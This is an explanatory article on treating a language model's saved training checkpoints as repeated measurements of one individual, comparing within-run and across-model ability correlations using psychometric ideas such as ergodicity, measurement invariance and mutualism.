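# Training checkpoints as repeated measurements of one AI model: what they show about the structure of its capabilities

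## What checkpoints are, and how they resemble repeated tests of one person

A training checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, from one point in its training. Developers save checkpoints mainly so they can resume training after a crash. Some also publish them, so anyone can give the partly trained model the same tests as the finished one. A training run is the whole process of training one model, from random starting weights to the final model. Test results from a few dozen checkpoints of one run are something like one pupil's school record.

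Most of what researchers know about how language models' abilities are related comes from testing many finished models once each. Psychologists have long had both this kind of data and repeated tests of one person, and have found that the two can give different results. The comparison is recent for language models because large public sets of checkpoints date only from the early 2020s.

### From training text to test scores

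A language model begins as a neural network with random weights. In pretraining, the stage that takes most of the computing power, the network receives passages of text and at each position assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. *How a model got its weights*, by Trott, gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and", where a good model assigns a high probability to "sugar". The error, called the loss, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if $p$ was one half and about 4.6 if $p$ was one in a hundred. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss and goes on to new text. Each adjustment is one step, and a run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

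Large models now go through further training stages, each starting from the checkpoint produced by the previous one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, describes the sequence. In mid-training, the model continues to predict tokens, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. In post-training, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

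The loss averages over every kind of text, so it gives little idea of when a model acquires a particular skill. To track skills, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the share of right answers, but faulty questions can distort it. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) discusses GSM8K, a widely used set of arithmetic word problems in which about 8.8% of the questions have faults. In one, the marking rule accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". When the faulty questions were removed, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth of eleven to second. If the way a model writes its answers changes during training, a fault like this could also affect some checkpoints and not others, and the difference in scores would look like a change in arithmetic ability.

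Given scores on two benchmarks for a set of cases, the correlation between them is a number from −1 to 1. It is near 1 if the cases that do well on one benchmark reliably do well on the other, and near 0 if a score on one is no guide to the other. With many benchmarks there are many correlations, and factor analysis is the usual way to condense them. Suppose that each score $x_j$, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own:

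$$x_j = \lambda_j F + e_j$$

Here $F$ is a latent factor, an unobserved variable that the analyst infers from the correlations. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly test $j$ depends on $F$. If $F$ also has variance 1, and the parts $e_j$ are unrelated to $F$ and to one another, then the correlation between tests $j$ and $k$ is $\lambda_j\lambda_k$. For example, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.72. Real analyses often need more than one factor.

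The factor $F$ summarizes how scores varied together in one particular set of cases, and a different set can yield a different factor. The mathematics therefore doesn't show that $F$ is a thing inside each model, something like general ability.

### Models, tests and occasions

In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Raymond Cattell pictured psychological data as a box with three edges: persons, tests and occasions. Each entry in this "data box" is a score $x_{ijt}$, for individual $i$ on test $j$ at occasion $t$. Truong and colleagues find the same structure in tests of people and of AI models. In the simplest case, both produce a table of subjects by questions, from which the analyst estimates a fixed ability $\theta_i$ for each subject. When abilities change, the table also needs dates, and the analyst estimates a trajectory $\theta_i(t)$ instead.

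An across-model study correlates two tests across different models at a fixed point in training, normally the end, while a within-run study correlates them across the checkpoints of one model. Cattell called the corresponding studies of people R-technique and P-technique, respectively. The K2-Horizon release supports both kinds of study, with six models and between 36 and 70 public checkpoints for each. A correlation between coding and mathematics across the finished models would rest on six points, while the same correlation within the largest model's run could rest on 68.

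The correlation across finished models can differ from the correlation across checkpoints of one model, because different things vary in each case. Finished models differ in size, funding, data and their developers' priorities. A developer with a lot of computing power tends to get a model that is good at both coding and mathematics, and this alone produces a high correlation between the two. Within one training run, the developer and the model's size stay constant, but the amount of training increases and the developer may change the data or settings.

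The first question is whether abilities that correlate across models also rise and stall together within a run, with similar factors and loadings. Statisticians call the condition under which the two sets of correlations must match ergodicity. The second is whether tasks come in the same order. Within a run, tasks can be ranked by emergence point, the first checkpoint at which the score passes a stated threshold. That ranking may differ in another run, and it may differ from the ranking based on finished models, where the easy tasks are those that even weak models pass. A matching order would not show that the correlations match, because two skills can appear in the same order in every run and still be unrelated.

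### How far the comparison with a person goes

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, uses the term "longitudinal analysis" for the study of how mechanisms form and change over training. Psychologists use the same word for studies that return to the same people over years. Trott likens the approach to research on the milestones of infant language, where the sequence of changes is evidence about how a child learns. In both cases the same individual takes comparable tests at known times, and each state develops from the one before. Neighbouring measurements also resemble each other in both, so 68 checkpoints carry much less information than 68 unrelated models would.

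Infants and early checkpoints are also both hard to test because they cannot yet follow instructions. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* with a creativity test that asks people to produce unrelated words. Early checkpoints rarely produce suitable words at all, so the researchers listed ten words in the prompt and computed the probability that the model gave to each possible choice of three. This version can be used from the start of training, but it measures something different from the original test. The models mostly repeated the listed words, with little preference for the unrelated ones.

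Checkpoints differ from repeated tests of one person in several ways, some of which make models easier to study. A pupil who sits a test may learn from it, and Truong and colleagues treat this as a central difficulty in measuring people. A checkpoint is a saved file whose weights do not change when it answers questions, so a researcher can repeat a test, reword it, or write a new one years later and apply it to a checkpoint from the first hour of training. A model can still get practice from its training text. If a benchmark's questions appear there, later checkpoints have been trained on questions that earlier ones had not, and the score may rise for reasons that have little to do with skill.

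Checkpoints also allow exact copies. A researcher can train one copy as originally planned and another on different data, a form of control that is never available in a study of a single person. K2-Horizon's developers used copying for a practical purpose. They trained five specialists from the last mid-training checkpoint of their largest model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and then merged the five sets of weights into one model within minutes. Unlike a person's life history, a record of checkpoints can therefore branch and merge, so an analyst who wants to read it as a single history has to choose a path through it.

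A more serious problem is that a model's scores mostly rise in one steep climb during training, whereas an adult tested day after day has good and bad days around a fairly stable level. A within-person correlation measures those daily ups and downs. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which trained on 300 billion tokens each, on simple English word forms, such as "I am" versus "I are". Performance stayed flat for somewhat less than the first 100 million tokens, climbed until somewhere between 1 and 10 billion, and then levelled off. The climb ended within about the first 3% of the run.

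Any two scores that both rise will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Suppose five successive checkpoints score 10, 30, 40, 60 and 70 on one test and 10, 20, 40, 50 and 70 on another. The scores correlate at 0.97. But the first test gains 20, 10, 20 and 10 points while the second gains 10, 20, 10 and 20, so the gains (the first differences) correlate at exactly −1, because one skill always improved slowly when the other improved quickly. A raw within-run correlation near 1 is therefore almost no evidence of a common factor. The fairer human comparison is with a growing child, whose height and vocabulary also rise together.

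It is also unclear what counts as one individual. The natural candidate is the run, with its own random starting weights and order of data. But if a developer repeats the run with a different seed, the number that fixes those random choices, most people would call the result the same model. On that view, the individual is the recipe, meaning the architecture, data and settings that the two runs share. A looser choice is the family, the set of models of different sizes that one developer trains in much the same way. The choice affects a study's results because it determines which differences count as variation between individuals. Averaging over seeds, for example, treats whatever is peculiar to one run as noise, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*. No definition is right for every purpose, but a study that compares "one model" with "many models" has to use one, and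 often doesn't say which.

### Which training runs are open to study

Most public checkpoints come from non-profit and academic groups. Later releases followed the example of Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the original suite as 16 models trained on the same data in the same order, so that differences between sizes cannot come from differences in the text. The OLMo models and DataDecide come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, and Amber and the K2 series come from LLM360, a project based at MBZUAI. The table gives model sizes in millions (M) or billions (B) of weights, also called parameters; T stands for trillions.

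| Suite | Model sizes | Training tokens | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 14M to 12B | 300B | 154 per model: steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps (about 2B tokens) |
| Amber (2023) | 7B | 1.26T | 360, about 3.5B tokens apart |
| K2 (2024) | 65B | 1.4T | Intermediate checkpoints of a two-stage run |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | About 4T in the main phase of the 7B | For the 7B, from 1B tokens onward, in places 1,000 steps (about 4B tokens) apart |
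| DataDecide (2025) | 4M to 1B | Up to 100B | Along 1,050 small runs: 25 data mixtures, 14 sizes, 3 seeds |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | 7B, 32B | 5.9T in the main phase of the 7B | For the 7B, from all three stages, in places 1,000 steps (about 4B tokens) apart |
| K2-Horizon (2026) | 0.9B to 375B | 5T to 22T in pretraining | 380 over six models |

The spacing of checkpoints matters as much as their number. Pythia's doubling steps put half a dozen checkpoints before the 100-million-token mark, where the models begin to pick up word forms. The earliest public checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B comes after 1 billion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), and Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found no OLMo 3 checkpoints near the onset either. Pythia is therefore the better record of the first things a model learns, but a poor record of harder skills,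 which its models hardly acquire. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which skills emerge, left out every Pythia model below 410 million parameters because of weak performance, and used about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of the larger runs.

As of early December 2026, the largest training run with an itemised list of public checkpoints is that of K2-Horizon, which has 375 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so only some of its weights (23 billion) are used to process any one token. MBZUAI (2026) launched the family on 3 September, describing it as the largest fully open models in history. At that stage, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, a page for users of the model, described the intermediate checkpoints as still to come. The November technical report links to 68 of them. According to the newsletter Interconnects,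 the previous large model in the series, K2-V2, had 70 billion parameters, was trained on 12 trillion tokens and came with several checkpoints from various stages of training.

The new checkpoints cover a long training run but are widely spaced. The 375B model saw about 17 trillion tokens in pretraining and mid-training. Even if all 68 checkpoints came from those stages, they would be 250 billion tokens apart on average, nearly the length of an entire Pythia run. They are valuable because the model ends up with abilities far beyond those of the models in the older suites. *K2-Horizon* reports a score of 65.3% on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of multi-step work with software tools, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

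Marin, an open project whose full-time engineers work for the non-profit Open Athena, may provide a larger record. It finished pretraining a 535-billion-parameter model on 5 November, according to Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) lists training checkpoints among the things Marin provides. Smaller additions this autumn include Apertus 1.5, whose major intermediate checkpoints are public according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), and Prelude 9B, from the European consortium OpenEuroLLM. Prelude 9B came out on 2 December with checkpoints and training logs, but the data for its last phase had not yet been released, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026). The American company Arcee released one early-stage checkpoint with its 400-billion-parameter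 Trinity Large, VentureBeat reported. With a single checkpoint, researchers can compare the model before and after post-training but can't trace how it changed over the course of training.

The leading laboratories do not publish the checkpoints of their main models. Claude and GPT are available only through an API, a paid connection to the company's servers (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, lecture, October 2026), so outsiders cannot download even the finished weights. Companies that do release weights usually release only the finished ones. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 27 open-weight releases and found none that met its criteria for access to training code or for reproducible data. Without the code and data, outsiders cannot repeat the training run to recreate the missing checkpoints.

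## When one individual's structure must match the population's

Ergodicity is the condition under which correlations within one training run must match those across models. The idea comes from thermodynamics. The psychologist Peter Molenaar brought it into psychology in a 2004 paper, where he argued that the usual studies of many people at one moment leave out the scientific study of the individual.

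### The two conditions

Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, gives two conditions under which one individual's structure must match the population's when scores are normally distributed. The first is homogeneity, which means that every individual follows exactly the same process, with the same parameter values. The second is stationarity, which means that the statistics of the process don't change over time, so the mean stays level, there are no cycles, and the relation between scores on two occasions depends only on how far apart the occasions are. If both conditions hold, one individual followed for long enough gives the same means, correlations and factor loadings as a large group tested once.

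Homogeneity also requires each person to have the same mean over time, as Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) explain in *Ergodicity in psychology*. In an ergodic population, nobody is lastingly better than anybody else, and people score differently at a given moment only because they are at different points in the same fluctuation. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, compare such people to particles in a gas, which are interchangeable except for position and momentum. Language models of different sizes are plainly not interchangeable in this way, though two runs of the same training recipe with different seeds might come close.

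No training run is stationary, because training is meant to change the model, so its statistics don't stay constant. Developers may also change the data partway, as K2-Horizon's did for mid-training. Molenaar makes the same point about people: learning and development involve growth or decline, so they are almost always non-stationary. Things that nobody is trying to teach can also show a trend. In an example from Hamaker and Schuurman, a student learning calculus is more frustrated at the start than later on. Strict equivalence between a training run and a population of models can therefore be ruled out without collecting any scores.

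Molenaar concludes that without ergodicity, no lawful relation remains between results about individuals and results about populations. This is right in the sense that nobody can calculate one from the other without further assumptions. But correlations at the two levels can still be equal even though no theorem guarantees it, and evidence from one level can still bear on the other. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that researchers learned that smoking causes cancer, a process inside individual bodies, largely by comparing different people. When ergodicity fails, researchers have to find out by measurement whether the structures match.

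An analyst may also be able to remove whatever breaks the condition. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* (Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues, 2014) discusses simulations in which a single disturbance, such as a steady trend in the mean, was enough to hide an equivalence. Identifying the disturbance and controlling for it may recover the match. Taking first differences attempts this for a training run. It works only to the extent that the trend was the problem, and it does not correct for a skill that fluctuates more early in training than late.

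### Weaker kinds of agreement

Two structures can match partially. The weakest useful requirement is that both have the same number of factors, with the same tests belonging to each. For example, if coding and mathematics tests form one factor across models and factual recall tests form another, the same grouping should appear across the checkpoints of a single training run.

Equal loadings are a stronger requirement. If a one-unit rise in the factor goes with ten more points on a coding test and five more on a vocabulary test across models, it should do so within a run too. The comparison has to use points, because standardized loadings depend on how much the factor varies. Suppose two tests each gain ten points per unit of the factor, plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of five points. Across models whose factor values have a standard deviation of 1, the tests correlate at 0.80.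 Over part of one run where the factor's standard deviation is only 0.2, they correlate at 0.14, even though the loadings are the same. A low within-run correlation can therefore be consistent with equal loadings if the factor varied little during the period measured.

The order of difficulty concerns levels of performance instead of correlations. Item response theory, a family of models common in educational testing, gives the chance that a test-taker with ability $\theta$ answers question $j$ correctly. A common version is

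$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

where $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty. If the difficulties are the same for all models at all times, and all questions discriminate equally, then a rising $\theta$ takes the questions past any threshold in order of difficulty. This is true of fast and slow runs alike. With unequal discriminations the order can depend on the threshold. A question with $b = 0$ and $a = 1$ reaches a 50% success rate before one with $b = 0.5$ and $a = 3$, but reaches 90% after it.

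Models with equal loadings can still reach the threshold on tasks in different orders. Two models may gain from the factor at the same rate on every task, but a constant advantage for one of them on one task can change which task passes the threshold first.

### Splitting a correlation in two

When scores come from several models at several checkpoints each, the covariance of two tasks (the average product of their deviations from the mean) splits exactly into two parts. Write $x_{it}$ and $y_{it}$ for the scores of model $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and $\bar{x}_i$ and $\bar{y}_i$ for that model's averages. With equally many checkpoints per model,

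$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,y) = \operatorname{Cov}(\bar{x}_i, \bar{y}_i) + \text{average over } i \text{ of } \operatorname{Cov}(x_{it}, y_{it})$$

The between part measures whether models with higher average scores on one task also have higher average scores on the other, and the within part measures whether the two scores move together during a run. In an ergodic population followed for long enough, all models have the same averages, so the between part is zero and only the within part remains.

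The two parts of the formula need not even have the same sign. For example, three models might have average scores of (30, 30), (50, 50) and (70, 70) on two tasks. In each run, the first score rises by eight points around its average while the second falls by eight, as might happen if the developer gradually replaced training text for the second task with text for the first.

| Model | Early checkpoint | Middle checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
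|---|---|---|---|
| A | (26, 34) | (30, 30) | (34, 26) |
| B | (46, 54) | (50, 50) | (54, 46) |
| C | (66, 74) | (70, 70) | (74, 66) |

The three averages have a variance of 266.7 on each task and a covariance of 266.7, so the correlation between models is +1. Within each run, the variance is 10.7 and the covariance is −10.7, so the correlation is −1. Adding the two variances and the two covariances gives a total variance of 277.3 and a total covariance of 256. The correlation over all nine points is therefore 256/277.3, or about 0.92.

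That last figure is an average of +1 and −1, weighted by the share of the variance that lies between models (96%) and within them (4%), so it describes neither the models nor the runs. If the swings were ±20 points instead of ±4, the two shares would be equal and the pooled correlation would be 0, even though the correlations between and within models would still be +1 and −1. A researcher who puts the checkpoints of several models into one factor analysis mixes the two correlations in the same way. One who tests only the late checkpoints finds a correlation of +1 and cannot see that the tasks compete during training.

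Reversals like this are familiar in people. In Borsboom and Haslbeck's example, anyone forced to type faster makes more mistakes, yet fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because skill improves both speed and accuracy. Hamaker and Schuurman have an invented example even closer to the table. Everyone who keeps a diary reports the same drop in anxiety after a drink, but on any given evening the people who have drunk more are more anxious. The process differs between people only in its averages, but that difference is enough to reverse the sign of the relationship between drinking and anxiety.

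### Whether a factor between people exists in any of them

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden went beyond correlations to ask what a factor is. Psychologists often say that general intelligence causes a person's answers on an intelligence test. Their evidence is usually a factor model that fits the scores of many people, each tested once. The paper argues that this evidence can't support the claim.

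1. Such a model relates differences between people on the factor to differences between people in their expected scores.
2. A cause must vary together with its effect.
3. In the model, each person's position on the factor is a constant. Within one person there is nothing to vary, so the position cannot be a cause of that person's answers.
4. One could reply that the person *would* have answered differently with a different position. But the model supports this only as a statement about some other person who has that position, unless people vary within themselves along the same dimensions on which they differ from one another.
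5. The model does not imply that they do, and it can fit well when they don't.
6. A good fit between people is therefore no evidence that the factor operates in any one of them.

Borsboom and colleagues spend the most effort on the natural reply in step 4. They argue that "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" only restates what is already known about less intelligent people, such as an imaginary John, although it sounds like a fact about Einstein. Height works the same way within a person as it does between people, but nobody had shown this for intelligence. For example, if Einstein puts on platform shoes, he becomes taller and can reach the shelf that a taller person reaches.

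For step 5 they cite a mathematical result by Ellis and van den Wollenberg, which shows that local homogeneity, the assumption that the same measurement model holds within each person, does not follow from the rest of the model. They also cite simulations by Molenaar and colleagues, in which one simulated person followed a one-factor model, another a two-factor model, and so on. A model with one or two factors still fitted the whole group's scores very well at any single time point, even when most individuals had a different structure.

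Borsboom and colleagues allow that something like intelligence could work inside a person, but deny that data of this kind could show it. They distinguish three possibilities. A construct is locally homogeneous if the same dimension describes changes in one person and differences between people, as may be true of arousal. It is locally heterogeneous if individuals have different structures, and locally irrelevant if it hardly varies within a person, as one would expect of a very stable trait.

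All three cases could occur among language models. If the main factor across finished models reflects the number of parameters, it is locally irrelevant, because that number is normally fixed during a training run. If it reflects the total computation used in training, it could be locally homogeneous, because that total grows from one checkpoint to the next.

Models are also easier to investigate than people in two respects. First, further training changes a model's level of ability, so a researcher can check whether a half-trained large model has the same profile of scores as a finished small one with the same average. Second, local homogeneity is easier to examine. Borsboom and colleagues call it untestable in people, because one would have to give John the same question many times and wipe his memory after each. Without that, a 70% success rate at John's level could mean that each person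 there has a 70% chance of success, or that 70% of them always succeed and the rest always fail. Answering doesn't change a checkpoint, so a researcher can give it the same question a thousand times, sampling each answer from its own probabilities, and see which is the case.

### Weinberger's objection

The philosopher Weinberger objected in 2015 that a variable can't be a cause only between people. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) sets out this objection before answering it. The objection relies on Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which analyses a cause by what would happen if someone intervened to set its value. In this theory, a variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one subpopulation, and Weinberger subdivides the population down to single persons. Anyone who says that variation in general intelligence causes variation in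 test scores must then accept that, for at least one person, intervening on that person's intelligence would change the scores as the factor model predicts.

Borsboom replies that a position on a factor is relative. If John's score on the general factor is 1, in standard deviations, this means only that 84% of the population is below him. We could lower his score to 0 by making him less intelligent, or by leaving him alone and raising everyone else until the population mean goes from 0 to 1. His standardized test scores fall in both cases, as the model requires. Rankings in general work this way. Vincenzo Nibali would have lost the 2014 Tour de France if he had cycled more slowly, but also if somebody else had cycled faster. By contrast, whether John smokes doesn't depend on other people, so an intervention on his smoking has to be an intervention on John.

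The reply shows that a purely between-person reading is consistent, but Borsboom does not find it plausible or desirable, and he accepts that a search for "genes for intelligence" hardly makes sense under it. His later view is closer to Weinberger's. He and Haslbeck write that a theory of individual differences needs at least one process inside individuals to connect the theory to their behaviour, but that it can leave open which process.

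This disagreement matters little to someone studying a particular training run, because Weinberger's principle guarantees an effect in at least one individual, which may not be the one under study. But Borsboom's point about relative positions does matter in practice. A model's factor score across models can drop from 1 to 0 when stronger models join the comparison, even though its weights are unchanged. Tracing a model's growth therefore requires a scale that doesn't shift when other models improve.

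### Whether a test measures the same thing throughout

Even a stable scale is of little use if the test itself works differently at different times. The condition that it doesn't is measurement invariance. In the definition that Adolf and colleagues use, scores $Y$ measure a latent variable $Z$ invariantly with respect to some other variable $X$ if

$$f(Y \mid Z = z) = f(Y \mid Z = z, X = x)$$

for all values of $Z$ and $X$, where $f$ is the probability distribution of the scores. Given the ability, $X$ has no further bearing on the scores. In their example, $Z$ is agreeableness and $X$ is the wish to make a good impression. If two equally agreeable people fill in the questionnaire differently because one of them wants to impress, the questionnaire is biased.

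$X$ can also be the individual's identity, or time. Invariance over time would fail if the way a model writes its answers changed, or if its later training text included test questions.

The factor model makes the condition testable. For individual $i$ at time $t$,

$$y_{it} = \tau + \Lambda\eta_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $\eta_{it}$ holds the latent factors, $\Lambda$ the loadings, $\tau$ the intercepts (the expected scores when the factors are at zero) and $\varepsilon_{it}$ the noise. Weak invariance requires the same $\Lambda$ for everyone, strong invariance the same $\tau$ as well, and strict invariance also the same amount of noise. None of these restricts how $\eta_{it}$ behaves. Abilities may grow, stall or become more closely related, and do so differently in each individual. Ergodicity requires all of that to be constant too. Training therefore rules out ergodicity but leaves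 even strict invariance possible.

Adolf and colleagues applied the distinction to three students from an older study who had rated themselves on a list of adjectives for 90 successive days. The analysis used six adjectives for extraversion and six for agreeableness. In one student nothing carried over from one day to the next, in another agreeableness carried over by a day, and in the third the two factors affected each other up to two days later. Yet for every pair of students, the preferred model had equal loadings and unequal intercepts. The same dimensions seemed to underlie each student's daily changes, but the ratings could not be used to compare fairly how agreeable the students were. The example is more an illustration than a finding, because the researchers chose students whose ratings showed no obvious trend and assumed the two-factor pattern without testing it. It is also doubtful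 whether the agreeableness items measured a single dimension in one of the three students.

The corresponding result for models would let researchers compare how much two runs gained on a factor, but not which model was ahead. Even requiring equal loadings may be too strict. In Molenaar's example, radar stations track several aircraft, where each aircraft is a factor and its reflected signals are the loadings. The loadings change constantly as the aircraft move, but the aircraft stay the same. If a benchmark's loading drifts during training, the benchmark may now measure something else, or the same ability may affect its scores differently. Correlations alone may not be enough to tell which has happened.

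### A general factor without a common cause

The arguments so far leave open where a general factor would come from, if not from a general ability inside each individual. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities help each other grow, a theory known as mutualism. Better short-term memory, for example, makes it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. The model borrows its equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

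$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

The level of ability $i$ is $x_i$. It starts near zero, grows at a speed set by $a_i$, and without help from other abilities would level off at $K_i$, the limit set by its own resources. $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and analysed the levels at which the abilities stopped growing. With independent resources and no helping, the abilities were uncorrelated and there was no factor. With resources correlated at 0.5 and no helping, as in the traditional theory of a common source, one factor fitted well. With independent resources and every $M_{ij}$ set to 0.05, the correlations were again about 0.5 and one factor fitted well, although the simulation contained no common source.

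Even such weak help produces high correlations when there are many abilities. Once growth has stopped, the equation reduces to $x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}x_j$. With two abilities and $M = 0.05$, the correlation is about 0.1. With 16, each ability gets help from fifteen others, which have themselves had help, so an ability that would have stopped at 3 on its own reaches 12, and the correlation rises to 0.51.

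In this model, two people can have the same general score for different reasons, one because of exceptional resources for memory and the other for language. The factor is a real summary of the group, but it isn't a quantity that each person has more or less of and that produces the scores. *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014) calls it an index variable without a causal role. The result also doesn't depend on every ability helping every other equally. When van der Maas and colleagues drew the values of $M_{ij}$ at random, with up to about a fifth of them negative, the correlations stayed mostly positive. When abilities helped each other strongly within four groups and weakly between them, the simulation gave four factors and a general factor above them, much as real intelligence tests do.

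If mutualism held for language models, a strong general factor across finished models would be weak evidence of a single underlying ability. More tests of finished models might not help, because in some cases, including the simulation with equal help, the mutualism model and a one-factor model imply the same correlations. Records of growth are more informative. In the simulations, a person's average early in development was a poor predictor of their final average, because final levels don't depend on starting levels or speed of growth. If training runs worked this way, the models ahead at early checkpoints would often not be ahead at the end.

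An intervention would separate the two theories more directly. In the mutualism simulation, raising the resources of one ability by 1 raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by 0.19, so most of the total gain is in the other abilities. In the common-source simulation, the same change raises the targeted ability by 1 and doesn't change the others.

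## What repeated testing of people has found

In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek et al. (2020) published what they believed to be the first full comparison of how mental abilities correlate between people and within each person over time. Over about half a year, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 each completed about 100 laboratory sessions, on up to six days a week.

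Every session included nine tasks. Three tested perceptual speed with tasks such as judging whether two strings of digits were identical, three tested episodic memory with tasks such as recalling a list of words in order, and three tested working memory with tasks such as holding four digits in mind while adding to them and subtracting from them. The participants also took the tasks before and after the daily phase, and the researchers computed the between-person correlations from those sessions. They computed the within-person correlations from each participant's daily scores, both unadjusted and with slower trends removed. Those trends were probably mostly gains from practice.

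### How far individuals departed from the general-factor model

To compare two correlation matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ for $K$ tests, Schmiedek et al. used the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much information is lost when one distribution stands in for another:

$$D = \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2^{-1} + \Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{-1}\right) - 2K$$

The divergence is zero when the matrices are the same. With only two tests, it is 0.67 between correlations of 0 and 0.5, and 8.5 between correlations of 0 and 0.9, so near-perfect correlations have a very large effect.

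The participants' own matrices, with trends left in, were an average distance of 5.90 from the between-person matrix. Chance alone would have given about 0.85. Even for the person closest to the between-person pattern, the 95% confidence interval for the distance ran from 1.93 to 4.03. The researchers also altered the between-person matrix in two ways for comparison. Making the three abilities unrelated moved it by 0.80, and making them perfectly correlated moved it by 11.36. They describe 5.90 as midway between the two, but 11.36 is so large partly because of how the measure treats perfect correlations. The 0.80 figure is easier to interpret, and it shows that the average participant's matrix was about seven times as far from the between-person matrix as one with no general factor.

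Participants also differed from one another, by 6.84 on average. Removing the trends cut this to 3.01, so practice had apparently affected people in different ways. Their distance from the population's between-person matrix hardly changed and was now 5.67.

The general factor, or $g$, was weaker within people than between them. The first row of the table is the sum of the nine tasks' weights on the strongest common dimension, scaled so that nine equal weights add up to 3. The other rows show how strongly each ability loaded on $g$ in a model of the average matrix.

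| | Between people | Within people, raw | Within people, trends removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights (maximum 3) | 2.93 | 2.08 | 1.06 |
| Working memory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Episodic memory | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Perceptual speed | 0.27 | 0.55 | −0.06 |

Working memory was statistically identical to $g$ at both levels, and its three tasks also came closest to having the same correlations within people as between them. But with trends removed, these tasks loaded only 0.16 to 0.44 on their own factor, so they shared little from day to day. What they did share was closely tied to episodic memory and unrelated to speed.

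Some of the weakness may be due to the smaller range of one person's daily scores, which lowers correlations even when loadings are equal. But a smaller range would not explain why speed lost its link to $g$ while episodic memory became more strongly linked to it.

Practice also changed what the tasks measured. The speed tasks' correlation with a standard paper test of speed fell from 0.58 at the start to 0.28 at the end. This change can't easily explain the main result either, because the within-person matrices were even further from the between-person matrix measured after the 100 days.

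Schmiedek et al. also tried to predict each person's daily score on one task from their scores on the other eight. Equations from the person's own correlations worked best, as expected, since those correlations came from the same days being predicted. The more informative result is that, with trends removed, equations from between-person correlations did no better on almost every task than guessing the person's own average.

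### Which dimensions the two levels share

Von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020), in *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, proposed a way to find what the two levels have in common despite such differences. The method looks for weighted combinations of tests and compares how much each combination varies between people ($b$) and within them ($w$):

$$\text{index} = \frac{b - w}{b + w}$$

The index is +1 if the combination varies only between people, −1 if it varies only within them, and 0 if it varies equally at both levels. The calculation has four steps:

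1. Average the between-person and within-person covariance matrices.
2. Rescale and rotate the tests so that this average has the same variance in every direction and no correlations.
3. Find the directions with the most between-person variance. The total is now the same in every direction, so these are also the directions with the least within-person variance.
4. Choose a cutoff, such as 0.1 either side of zero, and count the dimensions inside it as shared.

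In the typing example, suppose speed and accuracy correlate at +0.5 between people and −0.5 within each person, and all variances are 1. Overall skill, which is the sum of the two scaled to unit length, has a variance of 1.5 between people and 0.5 within them, so its index is +0.5. Speed at the expense of accuracy, which is the difference scaled the same way, has a variance of 0.5 between people and 1.5 within them, so its index is −0.5 and the two levels have no structure in common.

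Von Oertzen and colleagues applied the method to data from the same 101 participants after removing trends. Of the nine dimensions, two varied mainly between people, four mainly within them, and three about equally at both levels. The general factor was the most between-person dimension, with an index of 0.31. The most within-person dimension, with an index of −0.54, contrasted numerical speed with verbal speed. On days when people were better at comparing numbers, they tended to be worse at comparing letters. Von Oertzen and colleagues suggest that people have a limited resource that they can use for one task or the other.

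The shared dimensions were therefore narrower contrasts, such as memory for positions against memory for words and numbers, rather than the general factor. They may also be unimportant, because the index is a ratio, so a dimension can be perfectly shared while accounting for little variance at either level. The analysis used the average within-person matrix, although individuals differed a great deal.

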